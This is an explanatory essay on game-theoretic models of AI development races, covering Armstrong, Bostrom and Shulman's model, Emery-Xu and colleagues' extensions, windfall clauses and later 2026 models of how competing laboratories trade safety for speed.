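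If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, yet it may still cut its safety severely. Let Δ be its lead in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must choose a level just below *s* − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The second team therefore has a reason to overtake unless

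$$s - \Delta \le (1-\eta)s, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{\eta}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/η, or 1 if its lead is greater than η.

For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and η is 0.9. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to the second team, compared with 0.1 from the leader's success. The leader has to lower its safety to one third before overtaking it stops being worthwhile. A formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that the second team's safety is then one thirtieth. The leader is certain to win and has a two-in-three chance of causing a disaster.

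The leader is certain to win only because it has cut its safety. Its return on safety is 1, the highest possible, because its precautions are sure to be used. It doesn't add more safety because slightly more would make it lose the race. In this model, then, a likely winner cuts corners because of the value of speed, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim about likely winners concerns a fall in the return on safety.

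Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information tends to make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, η = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, η = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, η = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest in every case when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, a very careless winner is possible only if all the teams are weak. When they know everyone's, a very careless winner is possible whenever the top two teams are close in capability. As µ grows, a close race between the top two becomes more likely than a field of weak teams. With lower enmity, however, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own,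 as in the last row.

### The ratchet

Teams might reach an equilibrium gradually. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a race lasting some time would have a "persistent ratchet effect", in which each team repeatedly reduces its safety slightly in response to the others' reductions, until no team gains by cutting further.

The race with known capabilities fits this description well. The second team cuts its safety to get in front, and the leader cuts just enough to stay ahead, so the leader ends up no further ahead than when it started. Their safety levels fall together, staying about 0.3 apart in the example above.

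When nobody knows any team's capability, the steps become smaller. Suppose two teams with µ = η = 1 start at full safety and take turns choosing their best response. The first goes down to 0.82, the second to 0.70, the first to 0.62 and the second to 0.57, and they continue towards 0.5. If both start with no safety, the same process takes them up through 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48 towards the same level. Unlike a ratchet, the process can move safety in either direction. It also has no tipping point like the one among the five laboratories in the previous section, where a few cuts could permanently end all care, so a temporary lapse by one team has no lasting effect.

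The ratchet is an interpretation of the model, not a result of it. Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, and Armstrong and colleagues listed a version with gradual adjustment among the refinements they left out.

### What the model leaves out

Losing teams cause no risk in this model. If a careless team sets off a disaster before anyone else has finished, that team counts as the winner. A team therefore cannot free-ride on a loser's care. Nor can a loser's carelessness make the winner's precautions futile, whereas one airline's unscreened bags could defeat another airline's screening. A rival's cut in safety spending lowers the return on a team's own spending only by making that rival more likely to win.

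The other strong assumption is that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. A leader with known capabilities therefore has very little freedom to add safety, because even a tiny addition can turn certain victory into certain defeat. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager called both assumptions unrealistic. They pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results, so rivals could see how close they were, yet invested significantly in safety research. In their more general model, victory is uncertain and losers can add to the risk.

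*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-player model of whether countries would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, also assumes that the winner's safety alone determines the risk of losing control. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations.

### Sharing the prize

Lower enmity makes every version of the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Sharing the prize also reduces it, because losing is then less bad.

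In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. Their main concerns were unemployment and inequality. Under their provisional scheme, a company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of gross world product, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. If gross world product were $268 trillion, a company with $5 trillion in profits would donate about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

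Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the race with known capabilities. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let δ be how bad the donations are in a company's eyes compared with keeping the money, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The donated part is worth the same to the winner and the losers, so they compete only for the rest. The effect on their choices is the same as if enmity had fallen to

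$$\eta' = \eta \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau\delta}.$$

In the example with a lead of 0.3 and η = 0.9, suppose the companies promise to donate half the prize and δ is 0.2. Effective enmity falls to 0.5, and the leader's safety rises from one third to 0.6. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.33 to 0.54, even after the donation. A promise of about 71 per cent would bring full safety and raise the leader's payoff to 0.86.

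Small promises raise safety much less. If the companies gave away a tenth of the prize, roughly the share in O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the leader's safety would rise only to 0.36.

A clause also has to be believable. Bova and colleagues proposed that it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up profits while its rivals keep theirs. They acknowledged that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about loopholes and deliberate evasion.

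Who receives the money also matters. *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the proposal, objects that a winning company's managers would probably direct the donations. They would then control far more money than their small share of the profits, while their rivals would lose even the gains on any shares they held in the winner. This would give managers more reason to race. The essay proposes that all the companies agree on the same beneficiaries in advance. That would also bring the clause closer to Bova and colleagues' model, in which a donation is worth the same to a company whoever makes it.

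Sharing the prize also helps in a model of when two rivals would deploy a dangerous AI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found that a large enough share for the loser removes the pressure to deploy early, but that a larger catastrophe does not deter the rivals, because each would suffer it whichever of them deployed first.

The AI company Anthropic has since made a limited commitment of this kind. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it announced that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a fund it wholly owns, if its stockholders approve, with a further 2 per cent at the board's discretion for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If this were a promise of 5 per cent of the prize in the example above, it would raise the leader's safety from 33 to 35 per cent, whether or not its rival made the same promise. Pollard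 and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet decided who would choose the beneficiaries of their plans.

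## Races in which the loser's safety matters too

A laboratory that loses a race can still cause a disaster, either by running a dangerous test before the race ends or by finishing its own system afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited the space race, in which a US satellite launch failed in December 1957 and another succeeded two months later. If every attempt carries some risk, the danger depends on how careful both sides are. The researchers therefore extended Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model so that luck affects who wins and the loser's safety affects the risk.

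In their version, two actors, *i* and *j*, choose their safety levels at the same time. Capability and enmity work as in the simpler model, and an actor's performance is again *c* − *s*.

### Decisiveness

The actor with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. Actor *i*'s chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{e^{m(c_i-s_i)}}{e^{m(c_i-s_i)}+e^{m(c_j-s_j)}}.$$

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

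| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| *m* = 5 | 62% | 82% |
| *m* = 10 | 73% | 95% |
| *m* extremely large | 100% | 100% |

The last row is Armstrong and colleagues' race. Decisiveness is low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a version of an existing one. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, applied this to AI. A lead in resources counts for a lot if developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power, and for less if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

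Lower decisiveness makes a leader more careful, because a little more safety no longer turns certain victory into certain defeat. In the earlier example, a leader that was 0.3 ahead with η = 0.9 chose a safety level of one third and had a two-in-three chance of causing a disaster. When *m* is 5 and everything else is the same, the leader chooses 0.57 and its rival chooses 0.38. The leader then wins only 63 per cent of the time, but the probability of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

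Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that risk rises with decisiveness whenever actors do not know their rivals' capabilities, unless the risk is zero. For races with public capabilities, they proved only that risk is higher when the race is extremely decisive than when luck almost entirely determines the winner. In their simulations of these races, risk rises sharply with decisiveness at first, then falls slightly once *m* is above 20.

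Decisiveness also changes whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Rivals that discover they are close in capability cut safety drastically, while rivals that discover they are far apart compete less. In simulations with µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger, because actors that believe a race is decisive have more reason to cut corners.

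### The winner's share of safety

To let the loser affect the risk, they replaced the winner's safety with a weighted sum. If actor *i* wins, overall safety is

$$\hat s_i = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)s_j,$$

where γ is the winner's share of safety. If the winner chose 0.8 and the loser 0.2, overall safety is 0.8 when γ is 1, 0.65 when γ is 0.75 and 0.5 when γ is 0.5. Actor *i*'s expected payoff is

$$p\,\hat s_i + (1-\eta)(1-p)\,\hat s_j.$$

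The published paper considers values of γ from 0.5 to 1. Emery and colleagues had defended the lower limit by arguing that an actor that fails to build the technology is unlikely to add more risk than one that succeeds. They expected γ to be close to 1 if one developer suddenly found the decisive algorithm while all were working fairly safely. If progress was gradual, they expected the losers to have powerful systems too by the end of the race, which would bring the winner's share closer to equal. For races with more than two actors, the draft divides the loser's share equally among the losers.

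### Why risk rises with the loser's share

In all three information settings, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows. When no actor knows any capability, both choose

$$s = \frac{\mu\,[\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)]}{2\eta\,[F(\mu)-F(0)]},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more. *F* describes how capability and luck together are distributed. It depends on µ and *m* but not on γ, so γ matters only through the bracket in the numerator. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

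| Winner's share γ | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 51% |

Both actors choose the same safety level here, so the risk does not depend on whose safety counts. The risk rises only because both choose less safety. A share γ of an actor's safety work protects its own success if it wins, and a share 1 − γ protects its rival's success if it loses. As γ falls, more of the benefit of its work goes to its rival's success, which it values at only 1 − η.

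Emery-Xu and colleagues called this a public-good effect. They compared it with pollution control, citing the economist Todd Sandler's observation that states had cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. A state keeps more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts than of its nitrogen oxide cuts.

The size of the effect depends on enmity, because the bracket equals 1 − η(1 − γ). Moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 reduces the formula's safety level by 45 per cent when η = 0.9, but by only 10 per cent when η = 0.2. An actor that did not mind who succeeded would value work that protected its rival's success as much as work that protected its own.

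The public-good effect is a form of free-riding. Each actor chooses less safety because of how the benefits are divided, even if its rival has made no cuts. Emery and colleagues called it a moral hazard effect in the draft and described it as an incentive to free-ride on others' safety work.

A second effect, which the draft's introduction called the selection effect, appears when the actors differ in capability. Losers tend to be weaker than winners, and weaker actors tend to be less careful, so giving the loser's choices more weight raises the risk even if those choices stay the same.

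An example with µ = η = 1 and a fully decisive race separates the two effects. Each actor knows only its own capability. When γ is 1, an actor chooses a safety level of half its capability, and the probability of disaster is 67 per cent. If γ fell to 0.5 and the actors did not react, the probability would rise to 75 per cent, because the weaker actor's choice would count as much as the stronger one's. But the actors do react, and each chooses only a third of its capability, which raises the probability to 83 per cent. The selection effect and the public-good effect each add about eight percentage points.

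Both the draft and the published paper also use "selection effect" in a second sense. When enmity is below its maximum, a weak actor that expects to lose may choose more safety as γ falls, because its work will help make its rival's success safe. The most dangerous actors are then those of moderately high capability, since they are more likely to win than weak ones and their carelessness therefore matters more.

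When capabilities are public, the equations are too complex for a general formula, so Emery-Xu and colleagues ran simulations with µ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and *m* set to 5 or 10. Risk rose steadily as γ fell from 1 to 0.5. They attributed this to the public-good and selection effects, and then made their claim about shirking. But they varied γ and let both actors adjust, rather than holding γ fixed, cutting one actor's safety and observing the other's response. The rise in risk therefore does not by itself show that either actor was responding to the other's cuts.

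### Two equal rivals

The simplest case with public capabilities is two equal rivals, each with an even chance of winning. In equilibrium both choose

$$s = \frac{2\,[\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)]}{m\eta},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With *m* = 5 and η = 0.9, this gives a safety level of 0.44 when γ is 1, 0.34 when γ is 0.75 and 0.24 when γ is 0.5. The selection effect is absent because the two choose the same level, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.24 is entirely a public-good effect.

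Doubling *m* to 10 halves these levels, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by twice as much, while the return on safety stays the same.

### Does a rival's cut lower the return on safety?

The payoff function can test the claim directly. A little more safety changes actor *i*'s expected payoff at the rate

$$\underbrace{\gamma p + (1-\eta)(1-\gamma)(1-p)}_{\text{return on safety}} \;-\; \underbrace{m\,p(1-p)\,S}_{\text{loss from a lower chance of winning}}.$$

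Here *S* is how much more winning is worth to the actor than losing:

$$S = \hat s_i - (1-\eta)\hat s_j.$$

The rival's safety affects the return on safety only through *p*. The two actors' efforts add together, so one more unit of *i*'s work improves overall safety by the same amount however careless *j* is. Under the product rule, by contrast, a careless rival makes *i*'s work itself less effective.

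A cut by the rival still lowers the return, because it makes the rival faster and so reduces *p*, the actor's chance of winning. When γ is at least 0.5 and there is any enmity, an actor's safety work is worth more to it if it wins than if it loses, so a lower chance of winning always lowers the return. Emery-Xu and colleagues were therefore right about the return itself, for likely losers as well as likely winners.

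For example, if two equal rivals with *m* = 5 and η = 0.9 are in equilibrium and one cuts its safety by 0.1, the other's chance of winning falls from 50 to 38 per cent. The other's return on safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38 if γ is 1, and from 0.28 to 0.22 if γ is 0.5.

Whether the actor is tempted to shirk is a separate matter, because the rival's cut also changes how much the actor loses by going slowly. As the rival's safety rises, the net gain from *i*'s own safety changes at the rate

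$$m\,p(1-p)\,\big[(2-\eta)(2\gamma-1) + m(2p-1)S\big].$$

If a rival's safety spending raises the return on the actor's own, the two safety choices are strategic complements, and a cut by the rival gives the actor a reason to cut too. If it lowers that return, they are strategic substitutes, and a cut by the rival gives the actor a reason to become more careful.

The second term in the bracket concerns how close the race is. Speed matters most in an even race, where a small gain in performance changes the odds most. A rival's safety cut therefore makes speed more valuable to a likely winner, because it makes the race closer, and less valuable to a likely loser, because it makes the race more one-sided.

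The first term combines the fall in the return on safety spending with the change in what the actor gains by winning. If only the winner's safety matters, a rival's cut makes losing worse, which gives the actor another reason to hurry. If the loser's safety matters equally, the cut also makes the actor's own victory more dangerous. This makes winning worth less and weakens the reason to hurry by exactly as much as the fall in the return weakens the reason for care. The first term is therefore zero when γ is 0.5.

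### Likely winners and likely losers

If an actor is more likely than not to win, the first term is zero or positive and the second is positive, so a rival's cut always lowers the net gain from safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim about likely winners therefore holds in their model for every value of γ they considered.

For a likely loser, the two terms pull in opposite directions. If the actor starts from a best response between 0 and 1, its return on safety equals its loss from going slowly. Substituting one for the other simplifies the expression to

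$$m\,\big[p-(1-\gamma)\big]\big[p+(1-\eta)(1-p)\big].$$

The last bracket is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether *p* is larger than 1 − γ, the loser's share of safety. When its rival makes a small cut, an actor cuts too if its chance of winning is greater than that share, and becomes more careful if its chance is smaller. When γ is 1, every actor follows the cut. When γ is 0.75, only actors with less than a 25 per cent chance of winning become more careful. When γ is 0.5, every actor with less than a 50 per cent chance does.

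Equal rivals who share the burden equally are at the dividing line, so neither responds to a small cut by the other. Yet their equilibrium safety is lowest there. They neglect safety because they free-ride on each other, not because they respond to each other's cuts.

The next table shows an actor's best response to an equally capable rival, with *m* = 5 and η = 0.9.

| Winner's share γ | Rival at its equilibrium level | Rival 0.1 below it | Rival at zero |
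|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

In the top row, a rival's cut from 0.44 to 0.34 leads the actor to cut to 0.39, a reduction about half as large. In the bottom row, a rival's cut of the same size makes the actor likely to lose, and the actor becomes slightly more careful.

If the rival in the bottom row drops all safety, the actor does best to give up on winning and choose the maximum safety level of 1. It then almost certainly loses, but overall safety rises to 0.5. If it stayed at 0.24, it would have a 23 per cent chance of winning, but overall safety would be only 0.12. The actor prefers an even chance of surviving its rival's victory to a small chance of winning a race that is very likely to end in disaster.

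Economists had already found a similar split in ordinary contests, where rivals spend effort to win a prize and face no shared disaster. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) credits the result to *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987). When its rival tries harder, the favourite also tries harder, while the underdog reduces its effort. Each therefore makes the most effort when the contest is even. Cutting safety is a way of trying harder, and in the bottom row of the table an actor is likewise least careful when its rival's choice makes the race even.

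Kirkegaard showed that this pattern holds for many kinds of luck, as long as luck affects both contestants in the same way. It can fail if their methods differ, for example if one product developer is better at unconventional ideas and gets more variable results. The rule about *p* and 1 − γ could therefore fail in a race between a laboratory that scales up known methods and one that tries a new approach.

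A race with only two options gives a similar result when the winner's safety is all that counts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same logistic chance of winning for two states that can either pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster costs *C*. If the loser of a safe race gets nothing and decisiveness is 5, the paper's formulas imply that a state should pause when *C* is above these values:

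| Position of the state | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ahead | Any cost | 0.15 |
| Level | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 behind | 1.9 | 4.2 |

A state that is 0.3 ahead would win 82 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It will pause if its rival pauses, even if a disaster is no worse than losing, but it needs a further reason to pause if its rival races. When one state races, pausing becomes less attractive to the other, whichever is ahead. When *C* is 1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the state behind races. The paper calls this "Subversion".

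### A leader that gives up its lead

When the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, a more capable actor may be no more likely to win than its rival. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, with *m* = 5 and η = 0.9. It wins 63 per cent of the time when γ is 1. When γ is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.39 and its rival chooses 0.09. This gap in safety equals its lead in capability, so each has an even chance of winning.

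At γ = 0.5, an extra unit of safety protects both actors equally and changes the odds of winning by the same amount, whichever actor provides it. The actor more likely to win has more reason to protect the outcome, so it keeps adding safety while its rival keeps cutting it, until the race is even or the rival has no safety left to cut. With these numbers, a leader stays the favourite only if its lead is greater than about 0.49.

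In this example, the probability of disaster rises from 50 per cent at γ = 1 to 76 per cent at γ = 0.5. If both actors had kept their original safety levels, it would have risen only to about 53 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the public-good effect rather than from the greater weight on the weaker actor's choice.

### How a cut spreads

If one of two equal rivals cuts safety temporarily, their responses bring both back to equilibrium, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. But a lasting change in the safety level one rival prefers moves both to a new equilibrium. Suppose that γ is 1 and two equal rivals, A and B, are at their equilibrium of 0.44. A then comes to prefer a safety level 0.1 lower than before, for any given level of B's safety. B responds with a cut of about 0.055, which leads A to cut by a further 0.03, and so on. In the end A's safety is about 0.14 lower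 and B's about 0.08 lower.

The responses shrink because, when γ is 1, an actor matches only a fraction of a small cut. That fraction is

$$p + (1-\eta)(1-p),$$

which is less than 1 whenever there is some enmity and some chance of losing. For equal rivals with η = 0.9 it is 0.55. With a larger loser's share, a cut spreads less. At γ = 0.75 the fraction is 0.38, and the same change in A would lower B's safety by about 0.04 in the end. At γ = 0.5, B would not respond to a small cut.

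Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that autocracies consistently worry less about disasters than democracies do and therefore take more risks. They found that a democracy responds to its rival's corner-cutting by choosing less safety when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy.

An increase in one side's safety also raises the other's. When γ is 1, if A could commit itself to a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.44, B's best response would rise to 0.50. Both would be better off, with A's expected payoff rising from 0.24 to 0.27. When γ is 0.5, raising A's safety by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.34, would raise B's only to 0.26. Public commitments to safety therefore influence a rival most when the winner's safety matters most.

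Dixit found that, in contests without a shared disaster, a favourite that can commit in advance chooses more effort than it otherwise would, while an underdog that can do so chooses less.

### What the results depend on

Under the weighted sum, a careful actor can make up for a careless one. If γ is 0.5, an actor with full safety and a rival with none have an overall safety of 0.5. Under the product rule, if one rival was certain to cause a disaster, nobody else's care would reduce the risk. The actor in the earlier table that gives up the race and chooses full safety would then gain nothing by doing so.

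A related model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) does use independent risks. Developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, even one that loses the race, and in another version only the winner can. Safety can also become more expensive as systems become more capable, whereas in the race model a unit of safety always means giving up a unit of performance.

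Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely, but that a large enough subsidy can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. Once its rivals can no longer compete, the subsidized developer can put its cheap computing power into safety. They also found that when computing power becomes cheaper for two identical developers, safety falls if capability gains make systems harder to secure by more than extra safety spending can offset.

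In an August 2023 version of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues called two of their assumptions restrictive: that the exchange rate between safety and performance is fixed, and that actors know what their safety research will achieve. They expected a risk-averse state to invest less if it was unsure of the results.

Both actors also have to agree on how decisive the race is. In the published version, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that they might disagree in practice. A state that thinks luck will largely decide the race might still cut safety if it believes its rival expects a small lead to be decisive.

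The model has only two actors, who each choose once and at the same time. Neither can wait to see what the other does, punish a cut or reward restraint, so the series of responses between A and B is a way to find the equilibrium, not a forecast. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, distinguishes a technology leader from a laggard that may catch up. When the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

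## Models of firms that choose speed, entry and restraint

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, each actor makes a single choice, and more safety always means less speed. Four economic models from 2026 give firms other choices. In one, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In two, they choose only how fast to develop AI, while safety work continues at a rate they don't control. In the fourth, they choose when to release a product. Only the first deals directly with safety spending. The other three deal with other kinds of caution, such as going slowly or waiting, and help show when one firm's haste or restraint leads its rivals to follow.

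### Splitting resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. They found that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

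A simple contest shows why extra rivals can have this effect. Suppose that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, and that only the winner's safety work matters. With ten equal firms instead of two, the return on safety falls to a fifth of its former level, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. The return on speed falls only to just over a third, because a firm that becomes 1 per cent faster raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one rival and by 0.09 points against nine. Extra rivals therefore make speed more attractive relative to safety, even if none of them has cut its own safety work.

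Competition can make AGI so dangerous that firms would do better if nobody built it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identified a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

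Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 200. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, building AGI has an expected value of 10. If more competitors raise the risk to 40 per cent, the expected value falls to −20, and a firm with no rivals would not build AGI at that risk. But a firm that lets a rival win has an expected value of −80, so it is still better off by 60 if it wins.

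The cost of a catastrophe cancels out of this comparison, as it does in Tan's model of early deployment. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found that higher existential risk makes people more impatient and therefore less willing to invest in reducing it.

Extra resources for every firm always speed up the arrival of AGI, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms spend part of the extra on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make such a market more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

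In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and slower development, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have the same effect on private firms.

The response shows that firms' choices can be strategic complements, but not how much of the effect comes from a higher return on safety, the mechanism Emery-Xu and colleagues claim, and how much comes from having less reason to hurry.

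### Separating the ignored hazard from the contest

A laboratory may develop AI too fast because it ignores the danger to others, or because it wants to beat them. The economist Li Gan tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

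Going slowly gives safety research more time to produce results, and in Gan's main scenario a year of this research removes almost two thirds of the hazard at every later stage. But the laboratories also spend more months running dangerous systems. The net effect is the value of a month, *V*, which is the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. Total hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

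Suppose *N* laboratories are level, and one of them speeds up enough to finish a month sooner. Its systems create 1/*N* of the total hazard, so the total rises by *V*/*N*. In return, the laboratory gains in two ways:

- It receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate.
- It becomes more likely to win the leading position in the market. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards an early finish. If the prize makes up a fraction π of everything at stake for the industry, the better odds raise the laboratory's expected payoff by a fraction κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

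The laboratory stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

$$\frac{V}{N} = r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is the racing hurdle. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least this much.

If a common rule set the same research share for every laboratory, they would all finish together. Speed would then change nobody's odds of winning, and the industry would weigh the whole of *V* against *r*. The hurdle would be only *r*. The racing hurdle therefore has three parts:

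$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{discounting}} + \underbrace{(N-1)r}_{\text{hazard externality}} + \underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest}}.$$

The hazard externality arises because a laboratory that speeds up endangers all *N* laboratories but counts only its own loss. Gan's main scenario has three laboratories, with *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The three parts are then 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 per cent a month, or about 8.3 per cent in total.

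| | Hurdle (per month) | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which motive one removes first. Moving from a race to a common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent. If each laboratory first counts all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent. The average of the two shares is 65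 per cent.

The order matters because the effects of the two motives multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will give up a private gain, including a better chance of the prize, only for three times the reduction in hazard it would require if it counted all of it. With either motive alone, the laboratories would spend at most a few per cent of their computing power on capability research.

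These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest's share of the hurdle is large partly because it covers whatever discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain.

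The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make laboratories devote more than half their computing power to capability research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. But those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figures might be higher.

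A 69-month takeoff would also mean holding back a whole industry for a long time. If the common rule may add no more than 12 months, the lowest-hurdle solution is not feasible. Under the best rule within that limit, the laboratories spend 7.7 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent.

In Gan's model, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', more competitors can make a race more dangerous. Two laboratories devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent. Four devote 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81 per cent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard depends on the laboratories' speed, not their number. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises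 in every case Gan calculated.

### When one laboratory holds back

In Gan's model, a rival's recklessness reduces the benefits of caution and of speed in the same proportion, as it did for the invented companies ShallowMind and ClosedAI, so it does not by itself give a laboratory a reason to be reckless. A laboratory responds to a rival's speed only because that speed changes the laboratory's own chance of winning the prize.

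When one of several evenly matched laboratories slows down, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win. If there are more than two laboratories, an extra month of head start now adds more to each rival's chance of winning, because a head start matters most when that chance is close to one half. This gives the rivals a reason to speed up. But each rival also expects to gain more if it survives, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and therefore a reason to slow down.

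The second effect is stronger if the prize is large compared with what a laboratory keeps even when it loses the contest. With *N* laboratories, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a losing laboratory keeps, and by speeding up if it is less. With two laboratories, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down too. For rivals to slow down, the prize must be more than three times what a losing laboratory keeps if there are three laboratories, and more than eight times if there are four.

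Gan's main scenario lies exactly on this threshold, since it has three laboratories and a prize worth three times what a loser keeps. A small change of speed by one laboratory therefore has almost no effect on the others. A large slowdown does make them slow down somewhat:

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Research share of its two rivals | Catastrophe if it acts alone | Catastrophe if all three have the same share | Fraction of the common rule's benefit |
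|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

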